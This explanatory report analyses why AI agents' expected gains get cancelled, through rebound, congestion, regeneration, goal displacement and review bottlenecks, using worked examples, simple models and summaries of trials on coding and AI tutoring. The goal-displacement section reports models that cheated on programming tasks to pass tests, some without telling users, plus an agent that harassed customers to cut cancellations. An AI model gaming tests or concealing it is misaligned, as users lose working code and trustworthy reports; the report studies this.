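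In an invented case, a delivery company uses an agent to contest parking fines and wins 60% of its appeals. The city loses revenue and decides to hear appeals only in person. Each appeal now takes a driver a morning, so the company contests few fines and loses most of its gain, even though the agent's letters are as good as before.

Huang and Xiao's simulation made the ideal comparison for measuring regeneration. It ran paired copies of the same market, one in which sellers could adapt and one in which they were frozen at their earlier settings. Assistants that could cancel an unwanted add-on saved $13.70 per renter per day when sellers were frozen and $8.70 when sellers adapted. If the first figure is treated as the expected benefit, the sellers' adaptation offset about 36% of it.

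The sellers could take back only part of the benefit. About $3.70 of the remaining saving came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid for taxis, and the sellers' responses barely affected that portion. The parking agent might have a similarly safe benefit if it also reminded drivers to pay on time and avoid late charges. The exact amounts may not carry over to real firms, because the simulated sellers were language models with a limited set of options.

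Nobody can stop a real city council from changing its rules, so the delivery company would have to compare cities that changed their appeal rules with cities that did not. If its win rate also fell where the rules stayed the same, regeneration could not explain that part of the loss. The company might, for instance, have started contesting weaker cases because appeals had become so cheap, which would be a rebound.

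### Congestion

Suppose a consulate releases 20 visa appointments each morning and 100 people want one, so each person has a 20% chance. The first five people to use an agent that watches the website and books within a second are nearly certain to get an appointment. Once all 100 people use the agent, each person's chance is 20% again, so the offset is 100% even though every agent works perfectly.

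Congestion requires many adopters and a capacity that doesn't grow with demand. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) pose as an open question whether agents searching for their users could crowd a market enough to erase the gains from easier search. Existing protocols don't yet prevent such crowding. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), they let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and establish its identity, but none determines who gets the resource when many agents want it.

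A trial with five users would show almost the whole benefit of the visa agent. To test for congestion, researchers would need to measure the benefit per user at several levels of adoption while keeping the number of appointments fixed. If the benefit per user stayed the same as adoption rose, there would be no congestion.

Congestion often accompanies rebound, since people make more requests when requests are easier to make. The two differ in whose activity causes the loss. The consultancy lost its saving because its own partners asked for more briefings, whereas each visa applicant loses the advantage because other people use the same agent.

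### Goal displacement

Many purposes are hard to measure, so organisations measure a substitute, such as the number of requests closed or tests passed. Goal displacement requires a gap between the substitute and the purpose, and some pressure to score well on the substitute.

Suppose a housing association judges its repairs agent by the share of tenants' requests it closes within two days. The agent closes each request as soon as it books a contractor. The share closed on time rises from 70% to 95%, but tenants wait as long as before for working boilers. The agent has displaced the goal, and so have any managers who cite the 95% as proof of better service.

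AI models can do this without help from managers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines models that cheat on programming tasks and explains the cheating with Merton's 1938 theory, in which "innovation" means accepting a goal but reaching it by illegitimate means. Every model that cheated kept the goal of passing the tests and stopped following the specification.

Whether this is also goal displacement depends on which goal is meant. The models pursued the goal stressed in their instructions. But a user wants passing tests as evidence that the program meets the specification, so from the user's point of view the models had replaced the purpose with a substitute. The damage also depends on what the user learns. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict between test and specification in 84% of its cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its own.

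To detect displacement, the deployer needs a second measure of the purpose that neither the agent nor its managers can aim at. For programming, the paper suggests hidden tests drawn from the specification. The housing association could phone a random sample of tenants to ask whether their repairs worked. If both measures improve together, there is no sign of displacement, and if both stay poor, the agent is probably just bad at the job.

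### What agents change compared with earlier tools

All six mechanisms are older than AI. Some earlier tools, such as Philadelphia's automatic burglar alarms, also acted without review, but agents make the conditions for these mechanisms more common.

AI agents can easily repeat a task. A person negotiating a holiday rental wants to finish because time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues observe that an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and begin them long in advance. This ease of repetition encourages rebound and congestion, but it may not last, since whoever runs the crowded service can raise the price. For example, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages.

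Agents also act without review for longer stretches. A clerk who had to file every parking appeal would soon notice that the effort had become pointless, but an agent can keep filing. Requiring approval for each action may not solve this, because reviewers can start approving actions without checking them (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026).

Many agents also run on copies of the same model and may choose alike. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the shopping agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but that the mistakes add up if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces. Similar choices can also cause congestion despite spare capacity, as when every visa agent tries the same consulate and ignores a quieter one.

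Using more models to check the work may help less than their number suggests. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Finally, agents can produce documents, code and plans with less effort than people need to check them. Hill takes up Cao and colleagues' argument that organisations now face a "discernment gap", because they can generate plausible material faster than they can decide what is correct or worth pursuing. The gap makes recomplication and moved burdens more likely. It might narrow if machines make evaluation easier, but Hill distinguishes testing a proposal against a criterion from deciding which criteria matter and whether to commit money. The effort those decisions take need not fall as fast as the effort of testing.

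### A procedure for assigning cases

One case can involve several mechanisms, so a consistent classification needs a fixed order of work:

1. State the purpose in measurable terms, and say whose purpose it is.
2. Find the offset, using a comparison without the agent.
3. Trace the path from using the agent to losing the benefit, with evidence for each link.
4. Name as the main mechanism the one whose removal would restore most of the benefit, and as the secondary mechanism the one that would restore the next largest share.

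The expected benefit in the second step should come from a timed trial, not people's guesses. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that AI assistance would cut a task from about 97 seconds to 41, but it saved less time than that.

A hypothetical university fund shows how two coders could disagree. The fund makes 30 research awards a year. Before the university introduced a writing agent, researchers submitted 100 applications a year and spent 20 hours on each, or 2,000 hours in total. In a trial, the agent cut the work to five hours per application, so the university expected to save 1,500 hours a year.

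Researchers submitted 220 applications in the first year with the agent and 260 in the second. By then the panel could no longer tell strong proposals from weak ones by the quality of the writing, so it added an interview that took each applicant two hours. Writing took 1,300 hours that year and interviews took 520. The university saved 180 hours instead of 1,500, an offset of 88%. Similar universities without the agent saw no rise in applications.

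One coder classifies this case as rebound, because applications took less work and multiplied, and the other as congestion, because 260 applicants are competing for 30 awards. The coders may have had different purposes in mind. The university wanted to save researchers' time, but an individual researcher probably wanted a better chance of an award. That chance fell from 30% to about 12%, and no improvement in the agent could raise it for all the applicants, so congestion is the right classification for the researcher's purpose.

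Even if both coders agree to use the university's purpose, they could still disagree about why applications rose. Some researchers may have applied more often because an application took only five hours, and others because extra competition had reduced their odds. In the first year, 120 extra applications arrived before anyone had seen the success rate fall, which points to rebound. The other 40 came in the second year, when researchers knew about the lower odds, so congestion may explain them.

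The coders can then compare what removing each cause would do in the second year:

| Cause removed | Hours it would restore | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The 120 applications added in the first year | 840 | Rebound |
| The interviews | 520 | Regeneration |
| The 40 applications added in the second year | 280 | Congestion |

The extra applicants also attend interviews, so the figures overlap and the coders can't add them up. They can still rank the mechanisms, with rebound as the main one and regeneration as the secondary one. The interviews count as regeneration because the panel adapted to the agent and brought back part of the old burden. The panel did so because the writing had lost its hidden function as a signal, and the coders should record that link in the path.

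The ranking depends on estimates that are often unavailable in real cases. Researchers may have expected tougher competition from the start. If they did, some of the first 120 applications also belong under congestion. If the university knew only the totals, the coders would have to list both mechanisms without ranking them.

A reliable coding scheme can take a lot of work. Wang and colleagues revised their failure categories over more than sixteen rounds before two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa, a measure of their agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Coders could assign several categories to an incident without ranking them. A fair test of the six mechanisms would give all the coders the same stated purpose, so that disagreements about purpose are not mistaken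 for disagreements about mechanism.

### What recent taxonomies of agent harm leave out

Several taxonomies from 2026 classify what goes wrong with agents, but each starts from a failure or a recorded harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) want to trace harmful agents to the accounts behind them. They sort unintended harm by whether it came from the agent itself, the operator who set it up, or outside content that redirected it. Their scheme handles goal displacement well, as in their example of an agent that is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and begins harassing customers.

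Chocron and colleagues give another example that comes close to congestion, in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone. They classify this as the operator's failure. But thousands of well-configured agents could slow the same service by each sending a modest number of queries, with no faulty agent, operator or content to identify.

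*AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, has a category that seems closer to self-defeat, "functional and opportunity harm". It includes wasted resources and missed opportunities, but only where an agent has failed to perform its function properly. It therefore leaves out the consultancy's agent, which performed its function 15 times a month. A later taxonomy, *AgentDoG2* (2026), requires evidence of harm in the record of an agent's actions and excludes authorised purchases and expected computing costs. This rule is sensible for catching agents that exceed their authority, since otherwise every paid request could count as harm, but it also excludes the ordinary, approved activity that causes a rebound.

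Wang and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise while the agent is working, once something has gone wrong, or over a long period of use. They found 12 types in 695 incidents from two public databases. They had already excluded 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

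They also checked a sample of 280 records outside their original selection for incidents their search had missed. They found 23 more eligible incidents, all of which fitted the existing types. That is good evidence that the 12 types cover the failures people report, but it doesn't show whether they cover losses that nobody reports, such as the time lost to sending 90 courteous email replies a day. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires details about how the agent failed, which general databases mostly lack, but it can only record incidents that somebody has recognised.

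| Mechanism | Closest existing category | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | None | Growth in tasks that the agent does well |
| Substitution | Dependency that weakens users' skills, and effects on outsiders (Wang and colleagues) | Routine extra work for others; functions nobody had noticed |
| Recomplication | Undetected errors and poor visibility (Wang and colleagues) | Upkeep of many parts that all work |
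| Regeneration | Outside content that redirects an agent (Chocron and colleagues) | Lawful changes to prices, rules or procedures |
| Congestion | Overload caused by misconfiguration (Chocron and colleagues) | Crowding by agents that all work correctly |
| Goal displacement | Excessive pursuit of a proxy (Chocron and colleagues) | Managers who pursue the measure themselves |

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarises a broader 2024 framework by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, which lists coordination problems among assistants that lead to poor outcomes for society. The framework also identifies an "evaluation gap", because existing tests concentrate on the model, and recommends testing how assistants affect people, other agents and society. For the visa agent, this would mean a test with 100 users competing for 20 appointments, since a test with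 one user would show only that the booking succeeded.

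## Models of when a gain is cancelled

Whether an agent leaves its deployer better or worse off depends on how much extra work people take on, how much of the agent's output they can review, and how much harm its mistakes do. A simple model of each gives the point at which the gain disappears.

### Rebound

Suppose an agent cuts the time per task to a fraction c of what it was, and people respond by doing the task more often. Economists describe the strength of that response by its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the amount rises when the cost falls by 1%. If the elasticity has the same value e at every cost, the number of tasks grows by a factor of c⁻ᵉ. Total time, as a multiple of its old level, is then

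total time = c × c⁻ᵉ = c¹⁻ᵉ

Since c is less than 1, total time exceeds its old level only if the exponent is negative, so a reversal requires e to be above 1. When e is exactly 1, the extra tasks use up the whole saving. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves the equivalent result for money, that a fall in price raises total spending only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.

For an agent that cuts a task to a third of its time, the formula gives these results:

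| Elasticity e | Tasks done | Total time | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × | 0.33 × | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 × | 0.58 × | 37% |
| 1 | 3.00 × | 1.00 × | 100% |
| 1.2 | 3.74 × | 1.25 × | 137% |

The office worker's elasticity was about 0.74 when email replies rose from 40 to 90 a day, and about 1.07 when they rose from 40 to 130.

A better agent changes the size of the offset but not the threshold. With e at 0.5, the offset is 41% if the time per task halves and 24% if it falls to a tenth, because each extra task then takes less time. With e at 1.2, the offset is 130% if the time halves and 165% if it falls to a tenth.

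Real demand seldom has the same elasticity at every price. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* defines elasticity for a very small change at one price, which allows it to vary. For example, a team might triple its meeting summaries when their price first falls, then run out of meetings to summarise. Extending the first month's trend would then predict a rebound that does not occur.

### Review as the weak link

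People often have to check, correct or combine an agent's output before anyone can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models software production as a series of stages like these. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, according to a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is different from e, which measures how much more of a task people do when it gets cheaper.

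Let A be the agent's output, H the amount of human review and Y the finished output, each as a multiple of its level before the agent. If the agent's output has weight w, then

Yʳ = w × Aʳ + (1 − w) × Hʳ, where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Demirer and colleagues estimate from software developers' activity that σ is about 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. With equal weights and no change in review (H = 1), the formula becomes

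1/Y³ = ½ × 1/A³ + ½

If the agent raises its stage's output 2.8 times, A³ is about 21.95 and 1/A³ is 0.0456. The right-hand side is then 0.5228, so Y³ is 1.913 and Y is about 1.24. As the agent's output grows without limit, 1/A³ approaches zero, Y³ approaches 2 and Y approaches about 1.26, which is barely more than the team gets when the agent raises its stage's output 2.8 times.

The equal weights are only illustrative. The best fit in Demirer and colleagues' data puts a weight of 0.75 on the output of the stage below. With that weight, the team would get 1.52 times the finished output instead of 1.24, and the ceiling would be 1.59 instead of 1.26. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the team would get 1.47 times the finished output, with a ceiling of 2. There is a ceiling only when σ is below 1.

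Each additional human stage reduces the gain further. A second stage identical to the first would reduce 1.24 to 1.10. A modest improvement near the end of the process can therefore be worth more than a large one at the start.

These results are shortfalls rather than reversals, because in the formula Y rises whenever A rises. The team always finishes more than before as long as it reviews as much as before. A manager who expected 180% more finished work and got 24% more would calculate an offset of 87%, but only because the manager's forecast left out the reviewers.

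The gain reverses only if less effort goes into review. If sorting through the extra drafts took a fifth of the reviewers' effort (H = 0.8), Y would fall back to about 1, and if it took more, the team would finish less than it did without the agent.

Holding review fixed is a significant simplification, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, since people can use the time they save to do more review. If review rose by half (H = 1.5), 2.8 times the agent output would yield 1.80 times the finished output.

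*Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* models researchers who can divide their time freely between coding and other work. It finds that eight times the code makes them about 2.83 times as productive at any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. The software estimate's elasticity of 0.25 is below that range, so the two results do not conflict. The model suggests that the weak link limits the gain most where the people who save time cannot help with the review, such as when only a licensed engineer may sign off a design.

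### When checking costs more than doing

The weak-link formula leaves out what mistakes cost. Suppose a person can do a task correctly in T minutes. Delegating it takes a minutes of instruction and k minutes of checking. The agent makes an error with probability q, and the check catches a share f of the errors. The person redoes the task after a caught error, while an error that slips through costs L minutes to put right. On average,

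cost of delegating = a + k + q × f × T + q × (1 − f) × L

Delegation costs more than doing the task when this sum exceeds T. Solving for the error rate gives the break-even point:

q = (T − a − k) ÷ (f × T + (1 − f) × L)

If people also make mistakes, the expected cost of theirs belongs on the side of doing the task by hand, which favours the agent.

Suppose an employee can write a report by hand in 60 minutes or spend 5 minutes instructing an agent to write it. A check catches 80% of errors, and the firm loses ten hours for each error that reaches the client.

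| Case | Instructing and checking | Redoing caught errors | Errors that slip through | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, 15-minute check | 20 | 4.8 | 12 | 36.8 |
| 30% errors, 15-minute check | 20 | 14.4 | 36 | 70.4 |
| 10% errors, 40-minute check | 45 | 4.8 | 12 | 61.8 |
| 10% errors, no check | 5 | 0 | 60 | 65 |

Only the first case beats 60 minutes. With the 15-minute check, the break-even error rate is about 24%.

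An error can do far more harm when the agent acts on its output instead of handing over a draft. *The Headless Firm* (2026) therefore defines the cost of an agent's action as the computing cost plus the probability of an error multiplied by the liability it creates. In the report example, an agent with a 10% error rate whose output takes 15 minutes to check would be worth using until a missed error wasted about 29 hours.

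The person who decides whether to check an agent's work may not be the one harmed by its errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it without checking the result, or delegate it and check, while the institution has its own stake in the result. It shows that delegation can benefit the worker and harm the institution even if the worker is perfectly rational and knows how good the agent is.

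Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes to a missed error, but only 60 of them are the report author's. The author then spends an average of 11 minutes without the check and 26 with it, so the author skips it. As a result, the firm spends an average of 65 minutes, five more than without the agent. The author has moved a burden to the firm, which is substitution in the classification used here.

Huang and colleagues prove that a tiny difference in workers' skill at checking can make them switch from doing a task themselves to handing it over entirely, even when they can put any amount of effort into checking. They also find that a more accurate agent can make some workers less valuable to the institution.

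In the report example, if the author loses 300 minutes to each missed error and the agent errs 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile and the firm spends about 37 minutes on average. If a better agent errs only 7% of the time, the author does slightly better by not checking, and the firm's average rises to 47 minutes. The upgrade therefore makes the firm worse off, though it still spends less than the 60 minutes it needed without an agent.

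### When the extra use is worth having

The main reply to rebound arguments is that the extra use may be worth having, like the extra trips people take in an efficient car. At an elasticity of 1.2, if an agent cuts the time per task to a third, a firm does 3.74 times as many tasks and spends 1.25 times as many hours on them. This is a reversal only if the firm wanted to save time.

Supporters of AI's growth use the same reply. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that models process). It considers the objection that a tax would suppress the demand created by falling prices, and with it gains in productivity and welfare. Like those who raise the objection, the paper treats this rebound in demand as a benefit. It proposes delaying the tax until AI produces transformative growth, and argues that unemployment and inequality matter more than lower prices.

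### Energy as a test case

Energy is a good test of rebound because people often promote efficiency explicitly as a way to use less energy. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes Jevons as writing that, as a rule, "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". In the formula's terms, he claimed that e is usually above 1.

The record of computing before generative AI is ambiguous. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, the amount of computation in data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, but their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Energy per unit of computation therefore fell to about a sixth of its 2010 level. If efficiency had caused all the growth in computation, the elasticity would have been about 1.03, just enough for a reversal. But streaming and cloud services would surely have grown anyway, so the true elasticity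 was probably lower.

Demand for earlier services levelled off as markets matured. The paper argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, are different because they keep improving as they use more computation. It predicts that developers will reinvest even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency.

That shows how models could use more computation, but the elasticity depends on what buyers will pay for. The same paper says that performance improves with exponential investment in computing, so each further improvement costs several times as much as the last. Buyers may eventually decide that a slightly better answer is not worth the price.

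Two studies give some evidence of how buyers respond to the price of AI models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run price elasticities just above 1 and see limited scope for a Jevons effect. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found that demand was inelastic overall, but that some very cheap models spread to so many tasks that their total token use rose.

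One model's elasticity can exceed 1 because customers switch to it from other models, which doesn't increase total use. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presented the cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. With a further discount on OpenRouter, buyers there paid about 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra.

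OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that after price cuts, daily use of Luna rose 13.8 times and that of Terra 5.6 times, enough to raise spending on both. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as Luna and Terra but had not yet been discounted, rose only 11%, so the price cuts clearly attracted customers. But roughly three-quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models. Token counts are also a poor guide to energy use, since a customer who switches from a large model to a small one may process more tokens with less electricity.

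*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level despite efficiency improvements and more renewable energy. Like the Scottish coal figures, company totals such as this do not show how much of the growth resulted from greater efficiency.

AI may also change energy use indirectly, in the offices, factories and lorries of the people who adopt it. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for the United States. If AI cuts the energy needed per unit of activity by a share η, activity has to grow by η ÷ (1 − η) to cancel the saving. A 20% cut, for example, is cancelled by 25% more activity. This is the rebound threshold again, expressed as growth in activity instead of an elasticity.

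Their central estimates at full adoption are as follows, in quads, a unit of energy equal to about 293 terawatt-hours:

| Sector | Net change in energy use |
|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −0.22 |
| Industry | +1.25 |
| Freight and commercial transport | +1.12 |
| Total | +2.16 |

The total is more than three times the 0.6 quads or so that US data centres used in 2023. He and his colleagues reason that cheaper office work creates little demand for office space, while cheaper manufacturing and freight lead people to buy more of both.

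The signs in the table follow largely from the assumptions. No estimates of rebound from AI exist for these sectors, so the study borrows from research on other technologies, including ride-hailing and self-driving cars. It gives each sector a multiplier for how strongly demand responds, and energy use rises once the multiplier passes about 0.8. The assumed range is 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, so each range lies entirely below or above that threshold. Energy use therefore rises in over 99% of the simulations for industry and transport, but as He and colleagues point out, that figure is a poor measure of how likely the increase is.

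*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* recommends either caps on energy use or taxes to governments that want AI to reduce energy use. Caps limit the total directly, while taxes keep the price from falling as far as the cost.

### Cheap machine evaluation

Hill applies the same reasoning to machine evaluation, and hypothesises that making it cheaper leads to more of it. Hill starts from Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI named after Jevons and designed to return scores and decisions instead of prose. Organisations might check more cases, check intermediate steps as well as finished work, or have one model check another's checks. Legal restrictions or distrust of the evaluator could prevent this.

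The work that remains around each evaluation limits how low c can fall. If gathering the evidence is a third of an evaluation's cost, even a model that judges for free reduces that cost only to a third of its old level. Total spending on evaluation would then rise if the organisation ran more than three times as many evaluations as before.

Using a model could reduce or increase human work. Suppose staff at a firm check 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly payments at ten minutes each, which takes about 167 hours. The firm then uses a model to check all 10,000 and pass doubtful ones to staff, who again need ten minutes for each. If the model flags 3% of payments, staff spend 50 hours a month on them. If it flags 15%, they spend 250 hours, more than before. The break-even rate is 10%, the share that staff used to check.

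Hill presents the increase in human review as a deduction that nobody has yet established in the field, and the hypothesis is also untested. A study would have to count evaluations and staff hours separately, because a firm could check ten times as many payments and still use fewer staff hours.

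## Randomised trials with people using AI

Any estimate of rebound starts from the time an agent saves on each task. A randomised trial measures that saving by assigning the AI to people or tasks at random. Any other differences between the groups should then be due only to chance, so a large difference in the time taken is good evidence of the AI's effect.

### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which AI slowed down developers who had expected it to speed them up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. The developers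 forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools at the time.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made tasks take 19% longer. The confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 2% to 39%. The offset is 179% of the forecast saving, which makes it a reversal. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Users who wrongly believe a tool helps have no reason to stop using it, so a loss like this could continue for a long time.

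Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before each coin flip because other measures can mislead. Line counts, for example, can rise when AI writes longer code that does the same thing. But a fixed list also keeps rebound out of the results, since any extra jobs a developer would have taken on with AI could not be counted. The slowdown looks more like the case in which instructing an AI and checking its work take longer than doing the task by hand.

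Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other nine. Many of the five were specific to the study's setting, in which experts worked on large, mature projects with strict standards, so the result is not a good forecast for beginners or new projects.

The first trial is also out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. The second trial had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

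| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the figures alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR also considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined and answered METR's survey, 30% to 50% had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

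Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. An agent saves nothing on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. The total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

Other problems make the figures harder to interpret but don't clearly bias them in one direction. Some developers ran agents on one task while working on another, so they struggled to say how long each had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. A few left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

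METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the change. Even so, the returning developers' results make it unlikely that the 2025 slowdown was a lasting feature of AI-assisted programming. A reversal that disappears once the tools improve or people learn to use them is better described as the result of an immature tool than as self-defeat.

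Developers' experience with agents may matter as much as the agents themselves. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared work with and without agents on two "focus days" in industry. Developers using the agent did at least as well as unaided developers on both days in only one task, writing highly repetitive code for robot movements. Between the two days, the agent users' disadvantage shrank in code quality and readability but mostly remained in working functions. The paper cites the developers' inexperience with agents as a major factor and predicts that their productivity will change with training. Two days are too few to show how much it would change.

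*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, found no stable answer to whether the assistants raise productivity in general. It also found that results were more favourable when based on people's perceptions than on objective measurements, as in METR's first trial.

### Code that someone else has to maintain

METR's developers stopped timing each task once they had finished it and dealt with the reviewers' comments, but recomplication would show up later, when somebody has to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received a randomly chosen version of the finished code and extended it without AI.

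The new participants who built on AI-assisted code were slightly faster, and their code scored slightly higher on an automated measure of quality. Neither difference was statistically significant overall. In the first phase, AI had cut the original developers' median completion time by about 31%, and this did not noticeably harm the work of the developers who took over their code.

This trial is good evidence against recomplication for the tools of late 2024, because it measured maintenance time instead of inferring it from how the code looked. It can't exclude a small increase in that time. It also doesn't cover agents, because participants mainly used code completion and chat, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

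The design would also miss two plausible kinds of recomplication. The imaginary hotel group got into trouble because it had 300 automations, each of which worked, whereas these participants inherited a single new feature. Borg and colleagues list such "code bloat" as a subject for future research, and data from real repositories could better show whether complexity builds up.

They also mention "cognitive debt", which accumulates when developers think less about the code they produce. In the second phase, everybody was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. If AI mainly weakens the original developers' understanding of their own work, comparing newcomers would not reveal it.

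### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers usually report a tutor's effect on learning in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile. In three trials reported between June and October 2026, the effects ranged from a gain of that size to a loss of more than 0.26 SD.

The trial that found a gain took place in Sierra Leone, where Google and its partner Fab AI tested the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini model. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. According to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in the randomly chosen classes used Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. They introduced each topic, had pupils work through it in pairs with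 Gemini, and then led a class discussion.

Google has an interest in a good result, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The wide confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, is a bigger concern. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils who needed extra help with maths practised on the website Khan Academy, where its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available in a chat window. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. These pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without an AI tutor.

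The University of Maryland tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o before offering it to the whole campus. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors would add it to their course sites. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports that, where sections of the same course could be compared, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Students' recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower.

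| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| How they met the tutor | Teacher-led lessons | Optional help during compulsory practice | Optional tool on the course site |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
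| Measure | Independent maths test | District maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The amount of use helps to explain why the Sierra Leone trial had better results than the Tennessee trial. Pupils in Sierra Leone worked with Gemini because the lesson required it. Pupils in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo, and the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

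The comparison groups also differed. *Teaching with Gemini* notes that qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while the Tennessee control group had small remedial classes and often other maths software. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier educational software had larger effects when it replaced especially weak teaching. The gain in Sierra Leone is the effect of the whole package of devices, pair work and redesigned lessons. The Tennessee researchers also randomised the website and the tutor together, so they inferred the tutor's small contribution from other studies of the website.

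Low use can't explain the loss in Maryland, because a tool that few students use should have an average effect close to zero. Bartanen (2026) makes this objection in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, and adds that about 40% of the few students who tried the assistant had only one session. If 15% of students accounted for the whole average drop of 0.37 SD, they would have lost about 2.5 SD each on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

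Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or much of the difference arose by chance. The assistant may have affected them if, for instance, instructors who added it to a course also encouraged students to use outside tools such as ChatGPT, but this is only a guess. Chance is a serious possibility because there were only 30 instructors, so one harsh marker could shift the average. Across all the courses, the estimated loss was smaller, at 0.29 SD, and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

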